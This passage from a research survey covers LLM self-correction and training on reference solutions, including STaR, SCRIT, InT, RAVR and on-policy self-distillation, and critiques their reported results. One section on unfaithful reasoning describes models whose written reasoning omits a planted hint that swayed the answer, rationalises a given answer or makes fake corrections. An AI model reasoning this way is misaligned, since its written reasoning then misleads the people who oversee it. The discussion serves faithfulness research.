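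Most of the checks repeated earlier steps. The models seldom looked for the cause of a failed attempt, although DeepSeek-R1 did so in one geometry problem. It found that its triangle had an area of 81, but the problem gave an area of 288 for just one part of that triangle. It traced the mismatch to coordinates it had taken from the diagram's drawing code, which used a different scale, and started again. This counts as a diagnosis because it identifies a cause that explains the contradiction. Chen and colleagues found few others, though their automatic labels agreed less well with human ones for these rare kinds of step.

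They then took 62 cases in which a model's check had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each attempt after its first wrong answer and added a prompt with instructions and examples of fuller reflection. The model now corrected 43 of the 62 (69%).

This suggests that models can reflect more usefully than they normally do, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from reflection. The paper reports no comparison in which the model tried again without reflecting. If retrying alone had succeeded on 40% of these problems, it would have produced about 25 of the 43 corrections. The test also included only problems the model had failed, so, as in Renze and Guven's experiment, changing an answer could never make a correct one wrong.

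Even when a model is told about an error, it does not always fix it. In *FoE* (2026), Jiang, Dong and colleagues inserted messages into the reasoning of Qwen3-8B that pointed to an early mistake. In its first solution, the model corrected the mistake in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4% it edited the text but continued with the same faulty logic, which the researchers call fake correction. Reasoning models often solve a problem several times within one response, and in the later solutions the model made fake corrections in 64.2% of cases, made no change in 31.1%, and corrected the mistake in less than 5%.

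### Comparing an attempt with a reference solution

A reference solution makes an error easier to find because the model can look for where its attempt departs from a working derivation, instead of judging each step on its merits. Renze and Guven gave their models only the correct answer and scored the next try rather than the explanation. Two later projects used worked solutions to find the first error.

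In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, a problem, a reference solution and its own failed attempt, split into numbered steps. The model had to judge every step, then identify the first serious error and write one step to replace it. An error counted as serious only if it was a false statement or an invalid inference that the attempt did not later correct, so merely pointing to a different final answer did not qualify.

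The model then continued from the correct part of its attempt and the replacement step, without the reference solution. The researchers tried this on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 tries.

| What the model continued from | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The attempt, including the error | 29 |
| The attempt, cut just before the error | 31 |
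| The same, plus a replacement step written without the reference | 47 |
| The same, plus a replacement step written with the reference | 80 |

The reference solution clearly made the replacement steps more useful. But cutting the attempt at the located error barely helped by itself. The model solved 31 problems with the cut and 29 when the error stayed in. PaLM 2 had benefited from this kind of cut on much simpler tasks. Either the 4-billion-parameter model often located the error at the wrong step, or it could not continue correctly from the right one without help. Yang and colleagues did not compare the chosen steps with human judgements, so it's hard to tell which.

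The gain therefore came from the content of the replacement step. The prompt required this step to sketch how to proceed and include every key insight. A model could do this by copying the central idea of the reference solution, even if it could not identify what had gone wrong.

To test whether any hint would have worked as well, the researchers gave the model an excerpt from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems, the model found 11 solutions with this hint and 18 with the replacement step. But the researchers had selected those problems because the model had already failed them 16 times with hints, which biases the comparison against hints. The replacement step could also draw on the whole solution, including ideas that appear only near the end.

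The paper also reports that replacement steps raised the success rate per try more than twentyfold, but its rates do not fit the stated 32 tries per problem. If the model solved 40 of 334 problems at least once with 32 tries per problem, its success rate was at least 0.37%, but the paper gives 0.098%. Some conditions must have involved more tries, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

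Yang and colleagues guarded against leakage by asking the model whether its replacement step contained the exact answer, and they discarded the few steps that did. Their own sample problem shows how little this check can catch. It asks for the smallest possible number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of whole numbers that never settles into a repeating cycle. The answer is 2026. The failed attempt assumed that a sequence with finitely many different blocks must eventually repeat, and concluded that the number of blocks was infinite.

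The model's report correctly identifies that assumption as the error, but its reasons contradict each other. It suggests that the assumption holds for sequences with finitely many values, then refutes it with a sequence of ones and zeros. The replacement step adds that this sequence has exactly *k* + 1 different blocks of length *k*, which gives 2026 when *k* = 2025. The step passed the check because it does not contain the number itself, much as a redacted reflection can still contain 4 × 4 after a program has deleted the 16.

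The researchers kept only replacement steps from which the model had reached the right answer at least once. They fine-tuned the model on 1,076 attempts that ended in such a step, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. On four sets of new competition problems, the resulting model averaged 34.9%, compared with 32.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 25.1% before training. The paper's own average, 33.7%, also includes the training problems. The fine-tuning helped on new problems, but it added only about three points. The researchers didn't train a model on replacement steps written without the reference solution, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain depended on the reference.

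### Training a critic and then removing the reference

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that references can teach a model to find errors. It uses a method called SCRIT to train Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far larger model than most in this field, to criticise solutions. Before this training, the model often approved faulty steps when it judged a solution without help.

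The researchers collected 665,000 solutions from seven other models, half of them correct. Qwen received each one along with a different, correct solution to the same problem. It first described the main ideas and likely pitfalls in this reference solution. It then went through the collected solution step by step, stopped at the first error, and wrote a corrected version that kept everything before the error.

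Some critiques approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it did not match the reference. To remove them, the researchers had Qwen check each corrected solution from beginning to end without the reference, and they discarded the critique if Qwen found any fault. They reasoned that a critique that misses the real error will leave it in the corrected solution. Only 51% of the critiques passed, and only 27% of those on olympiad problems did.

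This filter is sensible but imperfect. The checker was the same model that had needed a reference because it tended to approve faulty reasoning. It also checked the correction rather than the diagnosis, so a bad explanation could pass if a good solution followed it. The training data included correct solutions paired with different correct ones, which should discourage the model from treating every difference as a mistake. But a critic that compared only final answers would also have classified these pairs correctly.

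Tang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen on 170,000 of the critiques with the reference solutions removed from the input. The tests also contained no references, and people had marked the first error in each faulty solution. The model had to find that error and write a correct solution, or recognise that a solution was already right. Its average score rose from 37.8 to 45.0. It improved by 11.3 points on grade-school problems and 7.0 on one olympiad set, but by only 0.9 on PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 58.9.

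A model trained on critiques that Qwen wrote without seeing a reference solution reached only about 38.7, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the reference solutions. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, leaving out the filter lowered the score from 40.2 to 37.2, which suggests that the mismatch reports hurt performance.

Training helped Qwen find other models' errors much more than its own. When it reviewed deliberately chosen wrong solutions, training raised the share of correct final answers from 39.7% to 50.0%. When it reviewed its own solutions, the share rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, and most of that gain came from one set of multiple-choice science questions. Across the five mathematics sets, the average improvement was about 0.2 percentage points.

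### Whether the explanation was made to fit the answer

Even an accurate error report may not describe how the model reached its correction. A model that already has the answer, $24, can start from that number and work backwards to find an error. Peng and colleagues' concern about rationalisation applies to error reports as much as to full solutions.

Researchers have studied a related problem by planting hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the model switches to it, the hint almost certainly influenced the answer. Another model then checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If it does not, researchers usually conclude that the reasoning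 is unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out something that determined the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which reasoning models acknowledged such hints more often than ordinary models did. However, that comparison covered only hints that appeal to somebody's opinion, on a single multiple-choice exam. The review also cites work that found frequent omissions in ordinary use, without planted hints.

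*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues, however, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so leaving it out is not conclusive. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a sound argument for it. The written argument would then be a fair account of most of what happened. A model may also mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence.

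Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it probably did not depend on the altered text. This test suits error reports because altering a report that guides a correction should change the correction. The InT experiment partly meets this standard. Replacing one step changed how many problems the model solved, which shows that the replacement steps affected what followed and were useful, but not that the accompanying diagnoses were right.

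Planted-hint tests cannot show whether the model finds its own error in InT or SCRIT, because both methods hide the reference on purpose. InT prompts the model to write the replacement step from the student's point of view, and SCRIT removes the reference solution before training. The finished text would look the same whether the model had worked out the error or inferred it from the answer. A more direct test would give the model a correct attempt and a false reference. A model that examines the reasoning should judge the attempt correct, while one that works backwards from the answer will report an error that isn't there.

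A plausible error report written with the reference in view therefore shows that the model can write an explanation that fits both the attempt and the answer, but gives very little evidence that it can find errors. If a check confirms that the report identifies the right step for the right reason, the diagnosis is correct however the model arrived at it, and it may be good training material. To test whether the model has learned to make such diagnoses itself, it has to find errors in new work without a reference. SCRIT passed that test on other models' solutions but made almost no difference on Qwen's own mathematics.

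## Fine-tuning on reasoning written with the answer in view

SCRIT was not the first method to show a model the reference and then delete it before training. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with problems that came with answers but no worked solutions. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, and the model was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round of training goes as follows:

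1. The model attempts every training problem, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep each chain of reasoning that ends in the reference answer.
3. For each problem it failed, the model sees the problem again with the correct answer marked, and writes reasoning that leads to that answer.
4. The researchers keep the new reasoning if it ends correctly, and delete the mark from the problem, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
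5. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything they have kept.
6. The fine-tuned model makes the attempts in the next round, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

The third step, rationalisation, extends the training data to problems the model failed to solve. Without it, progress would stop once the model solved no new problems. STaR tests whether reasoning written with the answer in view makes good training material. It does not test whether the model can find its mistake, because the model never rereads its failed attempt.

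| | Worked examples only, no training | Fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning | STaR without rationalisation | STaR with rationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of its training problems used | about 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 86.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Share of its training problems used | about 0% | 100% | 25.0% | 28.7% |

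The model was tested on questions outside its training data, so it did learn something that carried over. However, most of the improvement came from the model's own unaided reasoning, and neither comparison isolates what rationalisation added. On CommonsenseQA, the version with rationalisation trained on 17 percentage points more of the problems. Half of that increase came from rationalised reasoning and half from problems the improved model now solved unaided. The extra 3.7 points of accuracy may therefore reflect wider coverage as much as anything the model learned from seeing answers. On GSM8K, the version with rationalisation also ran for ten more rounds, and its lead of 0.6 points is about eight test problems.

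The gain from rationalisation on CommonsenseQA also depended on whether the prompts used in fine-tuning included worked examples. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out, accuracy was 60.9% without rationalisation and 69.9% with it, a difference of nine points, compared with less than four when they were included.

### Why the gain differed between tasks

Rationalisation had its largest effect on addition. GPT-J initially added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After one round with rationalisation it got 32% right, and after 16 rounds it averaged 89.5% on sums of one to five digits. Without rationalisation, it had to become good at each length before it improved on the next.

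The format of the task probably explains much of this. The model worked column by column from the right, writing down the digits of the sum so far and the carry. For 48 + 37, it would write 5 with a carry of 1, then 85. If the model is given the answer, 85, it can copy the digits and only has to fill in the carries. The hint therefore supplies most of a correct derivation, and the same procedure works for every sum. After further training on longer sums, the model solved many with nine or ten digits, which it had never seen.

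A grade-school word problem is different because you can't tell much from the final number about which quantities to combine. GPT-J could apparently hardly use the answer as a hint. In the version with rationalisation, it solved about 28% of the GSM8K training problems unaided. Showing it the answers to the other 72% produced usable reasoning for only another 0.5% of the training set, or about 37 problems. With so little rationalised data, a large effect on accuracy would have been surprising.

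On CommonsenseQA, the model failed 21.8% of the training questions and rationalised 8.5%, about four in ten of its failures. These chains usually need only two sentences, one about what the answer must be and one that connects the marked option to it. That makes them easy to write, even when they contain no argument.

### Correct answers without an argument

Zelikman and colleagues collected examples of bad reasoning that ended in the right option. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that the answer must be something one gets from learning about science, that this would increase knowledge, and that the answer was therefore increased knowledge. When asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text, it chose "meeting" and gave no reason. In a third question, a squirrel runs home and the model has to choose where a small dog is likely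 to be barking. It wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was a tree.

One example shows the hint's influence. Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the dataset's somewhat odd reference answer is the train station. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." The fine-tuning data in these experiments included some hints, and the model apparently learned from them that the marked option was always right.

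The paper also reports that 20 crowdworkers tended to prefer STaR's reasoning to GPT-J's original reasoning on questions that both had answered correctly. But the STaR reasoning they ranked came from a model trained without rationalisation, so their preference is not evidence about the quality of reasoning written with the answer in view.

It is less clear whether training on such examples does harm. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing rationalisation with more random sampling, which produces more correct answers by luck. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained without either technique. Their written working also degenerated into nonsense, and they stopped improving. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues also found correct answers with bad reasoning in their data (*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, 2023), but their model improved on most tasks anyway.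 They suggest that their stronger starting model was more likely to reason well from the beginning.

### What the check on the final answer selects

A small calculation shows why the starting model matters, and why the check works much less well once the model has seen the answer. Write *x* for the problem, *y* for the correct answer and *r* for a chain of reasoning. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a chain among those that reach the correct answer:

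p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

The prior, p(r | x), is the chance that the model writes this reasoning unaided. p(y | x, r) is the chance that the reasoning then leads to the correct answer, and p(y | x) is the model's overall success rate. The result, p(r | x, y), is the posterior.

Suppose a model answers a five-option question 1,000 times without seeing the answer. It writes sound reasoning 50 times (a prior of 0.05) and then picks the right option with probability 0.9. It writes empty reasoning 150 times (0.15) and then in effect guesses, so it is right with probability 0.2. The other 800 times, its reasoning contains errors that always lead to a wrong option.

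| Reasoning | Written | Ends correctly, so kept | Share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50 | 45 | 60% |
| Empty | 150 | 30 | 40% |
| Mistaken | 800 | 0 | 0% |

The check raises the share of sound reasoning from 5% to 60% without anyone reading the reasoning. If a stronger model reasoned soundly half the time and wrote empty reasoning as often as before, about 94% of the kept data would be sound. This fits Phan and colleagues' explanation.

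Now suppose the prompt includes the correct answer, and the model ends 99% of its responses with it, whatever reasoning comes before. If the hint changes only the last line, the check keeps 990 of 1,000 responses, and still only 5% of them are sound. Good and bad reasoning are now nearly equally likely to end with the correct answer, so the check no longer helps to tell them apart. For 60% of the data to be sound, the hint itself would have to make the model write sound reasoning in about 600 of 1,000 responses. It might, but checking the final answer cannot confirm this.

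GPT-J did not reliably copy the hinted answer, and the check rejected about six in ten of its rationalisations on CommonsenseQA. Some of those rejections may have removed reasoning that argued for another option, but the check mainly tested whether the model had followed the hint. The argument about the airport passed because its last line named the train station, which was the hinted answer.

Phan and colleagues measured this kind of copying. In a method they later abandoned, they trained a second model, the guide, to write reasoning with the answer in view. They compared its output with the unaided model's using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. In one run, the divergence was 0.61 for all the text up to the final answer and 42.5 for the final answer. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the guide was less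 than twice as likely as the unaided model to write its reasoning, but about 3 × 10¹⁸ times as likely to write its final answer. The guide had learned to reason as if it had never seen the answer, mistakes included, and then copy the answer in at the end.

### Replacing hinted reasoning with unaided reasoning

Phan and colleagues instead adopted TRICE, which uses the answer-informed reasoning only as a starting point. A model that sees the answer writes one chain of reasoning for each training problem, and the program stores it. The model in training then sees only the question. Whenever it writes a new chain that reaches the correct answer, that chain replaces the stored one. The training data therefore shift towards reasoning that the model wrote without seeing the answer, for which checking the final answer still works. TRICE also makes incorrect chains less likely, and does so more strongly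 as the model improves.

The experiments used a medium-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained only a short string of numbers placed before each prompt and left the model unchanged. BIG-Bench Hard has 27 varied reasoning tasks, most with just 150 training and 100 test examples.

| Accuracy on new problems (%) | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers alone | 19.4 | 70.4 |
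| Trained on human-written solutions | 58.6 | not reported |
| STaR | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Unaided reasoning that ended correctly | 77.9 | 64.6 |
| TRICE | 74.7 | 72.8 |

On GSM8K, the best result came from training the model only on its own unaided reasoning. TRICE did better on BIG-Bench Hard, but the version that didn't use incorrect chains scored five points lower, at 67.8%.

STaR's poor results here are weak evidence that rationalisation does harm. STaR trained for many steps on one fixed chain per problem, and on 19 of the 27 tasks the model could eventually reproduce those chains almost word for word. It also found no usable reasoning for about a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, while TRICE missed only about 1%. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Phan and colleagues also did not formally assess the quality of the reasoning.

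### Explanations for problems the model cannot solve

If a model always fails a problem, it has no correct unaided reasoning to learn from, and this limits reinforcement learning too. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples a group of responses to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every response in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Two projects from 2025 supply reasoning written from the answer for these problems.

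In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain the correct answer, then trained it to produce that explanation from the question alone. They attached the correct answer to each explanation without checking which answer the explanation itself reached. They added this training to GRPO and compared it with plain GRPO and with a version that used the dataset's expert solutions instead of the model's own explanations. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new problems from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty.

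| Share of problems solved (%) | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, 128 tries | 97 | 42 | 9 |
| GRPO, 4 tries | 91 | 39 | 2 |
| GRPO with expert solutions, 4 tries | 95 | 65 | 12 |
| GRPO with own explanations, 4 tries | 96 | 76 | 23 |

At level 5, the model trained on its own explanations solved more problems in four tries than the untrained model did in 128. Training seems to have helped the model solve new problems, not just solve more reliably the ones it already could.

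The comparison with expert solutions is more surprising. Zhou and colleagues say the model learns less from these solutions because, although correct, they are worded in a way it would be very unlikely to produce itself. In a related experiment that trained models to prefer a good response to a bad one, the models' own explanations did better than expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons. The paper calls this advantage consistent, but in the remaining comparison, a Llama model scored 50.2% on MATH with its own explanations and 53.6% with expert solutions.

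The experiment lacks a comparison model trained on as many chains written without the answer. It shows that a model benefits from having something to imitate on hard problems and learns better from its own wording than from an expert's, but it doesn't show how sound the explanations were. Zhou and colleagues accept that some are flawed and rely on the later reinforcement learning to correct the model's habits.

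Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, tried to make the explanation resemble unaided thinking. They gave the model the answer and prompted it to think aloud as if seeing the problem for the first time, without hinting that it knew the answer. They first tested this on 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts. For more than half of these questions, the model, now shown the answer, wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of any sign of the answer.

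In one case, the model had to choose which of ten renewable energy sources has the highest capacity factor, meaning it runs closest to its full output over time. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power because it assumed that water always flows. When told that the answer was geothermal energy, it noted that hydroelectric output varies by season and place, while a geothermal plant can run continuously. Seeing the answer seems to have helped the model use relevant knowledge it already had. But Lin and colleagues did not tell the model that a wrong option was correct, so the test does not show whether it would have argued just as coherently for hydroelectric power. Their prompt, like InT's, is also designed to hide the answer's influence.

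Both papers prove that reasoning drawn from the posterior is, on average, at least as likely to lead to the correct answer as unaided reasoning. If *s* is the probability that a chain leads to the answer and *μ* is its average over unaided chains, the average over the posterior is:

μ + Var(s) / μ

The variance, Var(s), measures how much *s* differs between chains and is never negative. In the example with 1,000 responses, *μ* is 0.075 and the posterior average is 0.62.

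The proof is correct but establishes less than it may seem to, because it counts a chain as good if it leads to the answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound. If the empty reasoning in the example had announced the right option, and so reached it with probability 0.95, empty reasoning would make up 76% of the posterior and the average would still have risen. The proof also assumes that the model, when shown the answer, writes chains with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Phan and colleagues point out that one cannot sample from the posterior directly, and their guide model learned to do something else.

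RAVR rewards hinted reasoning for making the correct answer more probable than the model's unaided reasoning does, without checking the hinted reasoning's final answer. It also trains the unaided model to reason similarly. The reward alone would favour reasoning that just states the answer. The prompt forbids this, and a penalty discourages reasoning the model would be unlikely to write unaided.

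After training with RAVR on questions from many subjects, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 35.0% with GRPO and 35.4% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. The test has only 198 questions, so the lead over DAPO is about 11 questions. On MMLU-Pro, a much larger test of general knowledge and reasoning, RAVR led GRPO by only 0.7 points. On mathematics, which was outside the training data, RAVR averaged 42.9% and GRPO 42.7%.

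When Lin and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead, RAVR averaged 45.0% on mathematics tests and DAPO 43.9%. They then removed the part of the training that makes unaided reasoning more like answer-informed reasoning, and results on the mathematics dataset improved slightly. They suspect that in mathematics the answer does little more than reveal errors and stop the model from overthinking. If so, most of RAVR's small gain in mathematics came from something other than imitating answer-informed reasoning.

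### Corrections written without seeing the answer

Another approach uses the reference answer only to check corrections. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 failed attempts by several models and asked it to identify the wrong step, explain the mistake and continue correctly from there. They discarded corrections whose final answer didn't match the reference. Because GPT-4 had not seen the reference answer, reaching it was some evidence that the correction was sound.

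People read 50 of the corrections and found that 46 identified the wrong step and explained it reasonably. The method, called LEMA, then fine-tuned open models on these corrections together with ordinary solutions, most of them also written by GPT-4. The control replaced the corrections with enough additional solutions to give both training sets the same number of tokens. On new GSM8K problems, Llama 2 70B scored 83.5% with the corrections and 82.1% without them, and Llama 2 13B scored 65.7% with them and 64.2% without.

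The differences are small, about 20 of the 1,319 test problems, and An and colleagues reported the best of about 20 saved versions of each model. The direction was fairly consistent, though. In another control, they removed the mistakes and explanations and trained on just the corrected solutions. Training on the full corrections worked better for four of the five models, all but the smallest. Describing errors therefore seems to help a little more than correct solutions alone. However, as with the mixed prompts of Alazraki and colleagues, most of the mistakes came from other models, and here a much stronger model supplied the corrections.

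He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, used no stronger model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted each problem once. If it failed, the researchers showed it the attempt, followed by a sentence saying that the response was wrong and that the model would start over, and it wrote three new solutions. If it succeeded, it rephrased its solution three times. The researchers kept 6,000 of the sequences that ended in a correct solution and fine-tuned the model on them, including the first attempts. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics and programming problems for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct.

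| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model | 50.0% | 42.4% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| The model's own attempts and revisions | 57.6% | 50.3% |

Training on the revisions worked better than training on the correct solutions, with fewer examples and fewer sampled responses (40,000 against 60,000). The model wrote both the revisions and the correct solutions without seeing the answer, and the stronger model's solutions helped much less than either. Like the ExPO result, this suggests that a model learns more readily from its own wording. It also shows that a verdict can be enough to produce useful training data.

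He and colleagues interpret the gain as learning from mistakes, but part of it may simply come from extra attempts. The prompt tells the model to start over, not to find the error, so many of the revisions may be fresh attempts. Telling Qwen the verdict and asking it to revise raised its accuracy on one competition set by only 1.1 points before training and by 5.0 points after. The fine-tuned model also learned to write an attempt, reject it and try again within a single response. Its answers became much longer, and some of the extra accuracy probably came from those additional tries.

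To shorten the responses, He and colleagues added a second phase that trained the model to match a copy of itself that was given the model's attempt and the verdict. Responses became about half as long, and average accuracy rose further, to 60.3% for Qwen and 51.5% for Olmo. Qwen reached only 51.2% when the copy was given a full worked solution instead.

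## Training against a copy that has read the solution

The second phase of He and colleagues' training uses on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra material in its prompt. "On-policy" means the student trains on responses it has just written. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPSD under that name, with a reference solution as the extra material.

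Privileged information is material that helps in training but is unavailable afterwards. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the idea to a 2009 theory by Vapnik and Vashist, in which the extra material only helped to identify difficult training examples and never entered the final decision. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers trained one driving agent that knew the exact layout of the road, then trained another, with only a camera, to imitate it. This worked because the second agent could recover the layout from the camera image. When a student cannot recover what its teacher knows, imitation can teach it to act as if it had information that it lacks.

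A reference solution contains both kinds of information. In the party problem, a student can infer from the problem alone that 0.75 applies to all 16 friends, but it has to do the calculation to find that the total is $24.

### How the copy scores a response

Zhao and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes one response of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher writes nothing. Instead, the program feeds it the student's response and records the probabilities it gives to every possible next token at each position.
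3. The program records the student's own probabilities at the same positions.
4. It measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and averages the result over the response.
5. It adjusts the student to reduce this average. The teacher stays frozen, which means that it remains the original model throughout.

The measure is KL divergence. Suppose the student has written "Bags needed = 0.75 ×" and can continue only with 16 or 12. The probabilities here are invented, and ln is the natural logarithm.

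| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.354 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = −0.208 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.146 |

If training moved the student to 0.5 for each number, the divergence would fall to 0.368. Each update raises the student's probability for tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it for the rest.

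For the full loss, let x be the problem, z the reference solution and w₁ … w_N the tokens of the student's response. Then

L = (1/N) × Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, z, w₁ … wₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁) )

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. The only difference between the two prompts that appears in the formula is z.

In practice, the largest gaps often concern style. In the set-up that Zhao and colleagues chose for Qwen3-1.7B, the average divergence was 0.85 at words such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", and 0.14 at mathematical words and symbols, though they measured this on only ten problems. To stop style from dominating the training, they cap each token's contribution before adding the contributions up:

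clipped contribution = min( p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v)), τ )

Zhang and colleagues use the same rule with a cap τ of 0.05. In the example, the contribution of 16 would drop from 1.354 to 0.05, while the contribution of 12 would stay at −0.208, so clipping can change the direction of an update as well as its size. Zhao and colleagues, who did not tune the cap's value, found that the cap kept the smallest model from losing accuracy during training.

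### Why it might teach reasoning

Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solution would train the model to continue a correct text, giving it no practice at the points where its own reasoning tends to go wrong. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) explains that fine-tuning imitates the solution itself, while OPSD uses the solution to set targets for the student's own tokens.

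Reinforcement learning from a right-or-wrong reward also uses the model's own responses, but the reward comes only at the end and credits or blames every token equally. A response that sets up the party problem correctly but gets the last multiplication wrong receives zero, the same as one that is wrong from the first line. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group of responses that are all wrong or all right. In Zhao and colleagues' run on Qwen3-1.7B, this was true of more than half of the training batches within 100 steps. OPSD still produces a target for every token of a wrong response.

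The student also never has the solution in its prompt, so it trains under the conditions in which people will use it. It has little opportunity to memorise answers. Training used 3,200 responses (100 steps of 32) to problems drawn from a pool of up to 30,000, so the student probably never trained on any problem twice.

Zhao and colleagues compare the process to a pupil who studies a worked solution and finds where their own attempt failed. They assume, plausibly, that explaining a given answer is easier than finding it. But the teacher writes nothing, so nobody can read its diagnosis the way they can read the error reports in InT or SCRIT. Its probabilities may reflect an understanding of the mistake, or just the presence of "16" and "24" in the solution.

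The teacher also evaluates each token in the context of what the student has already written. Once the student has written "0.75 × 12 =", even a teacher that has been given the solution will probably predict 9. The useful correction comes earlier, when the student chooses between 12 and 16. This may be why Zhao and colleagues saw no reliable improvement when they raised the cap on training responses from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. They suggest that later tokens become easy for the teacher to predict.

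### The results and how far to trust them

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems each from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, an American school competition, and HMMT 2025, a student tournament. The models wrote 12 responses to each problem without seeing a reference solution.

| Average accuracy on the three sets (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
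| Fine-tuned on the reference solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoints | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, final checkpoint | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoints | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Fine-tuning on the same solutions lowered accuracy at every model size. The paper attributes this to the solutions' concise style, which made the models reason more briefly when tested. OPSD evidently provides a benefit from the solutions that imitating them does not.

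In the best-known result, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 training steps and was 41.1% at the end, after 100. The test has 30 problems and the model answered each 12 times, so it gave 132 correct responses out of 360 before training, 158 at the best checkpoint and 148 at the end. One problem that goes from never solved to always solved would add 3.3 points.

The "best checkpoints" row overstates OPSD's performance because Zhao and colleagues picked the best checkpoint separately for each set, by its score on that set. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the three best scores came from steps 25, 50 and 75. No single checkpoint averaged 63.6%, and the best one averaged 62.8%. At the end of training, the gain was 5.4 points for the smallest model, 0.2 for the middle one and 1.6 for the largest. Zhao and colleagues say that OPSD matched or exceeded GRPO in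 every setting, but at its final checkpoint it trailed GRPO's best average on both larger models. GRPO's figures are also the best of several checkpoints, so neither comparison is quite fair.

An independent rerun supports the gain on the smallest model. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with four random seeds. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 37.4% to 40.4% on AIME 2025, less than half the headline gain. It gained 5.6 points on AIME 2024, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues had found, and 2.2 points on HMMT, where they had found 6.1.

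OPSD's efficiency is also easy to overstate. It needs one short response per problem, whereas GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. But OPSD has to run both teacher and student over every response, and Robert and Qader cite a comparison at equal budgets in which a training step on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 with GRPO. The method still depends somewhat on stronger models, because a larger model wrote the reference solutions, although none scored the responses.

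### Error messages instead of a solution

A reference solution contains no information about the particular attempt that failed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, introduces SDPO, a closely related method that uses feedback on the attempt itself. In its programming version, the student writes several programs for each question and a computer runs them on test cases. The teacher's prompt then contains the question, any error message or failed test, and one of the student's successful programs if there is one. As in OPSD, the teacher scores the original response and writes nothing.

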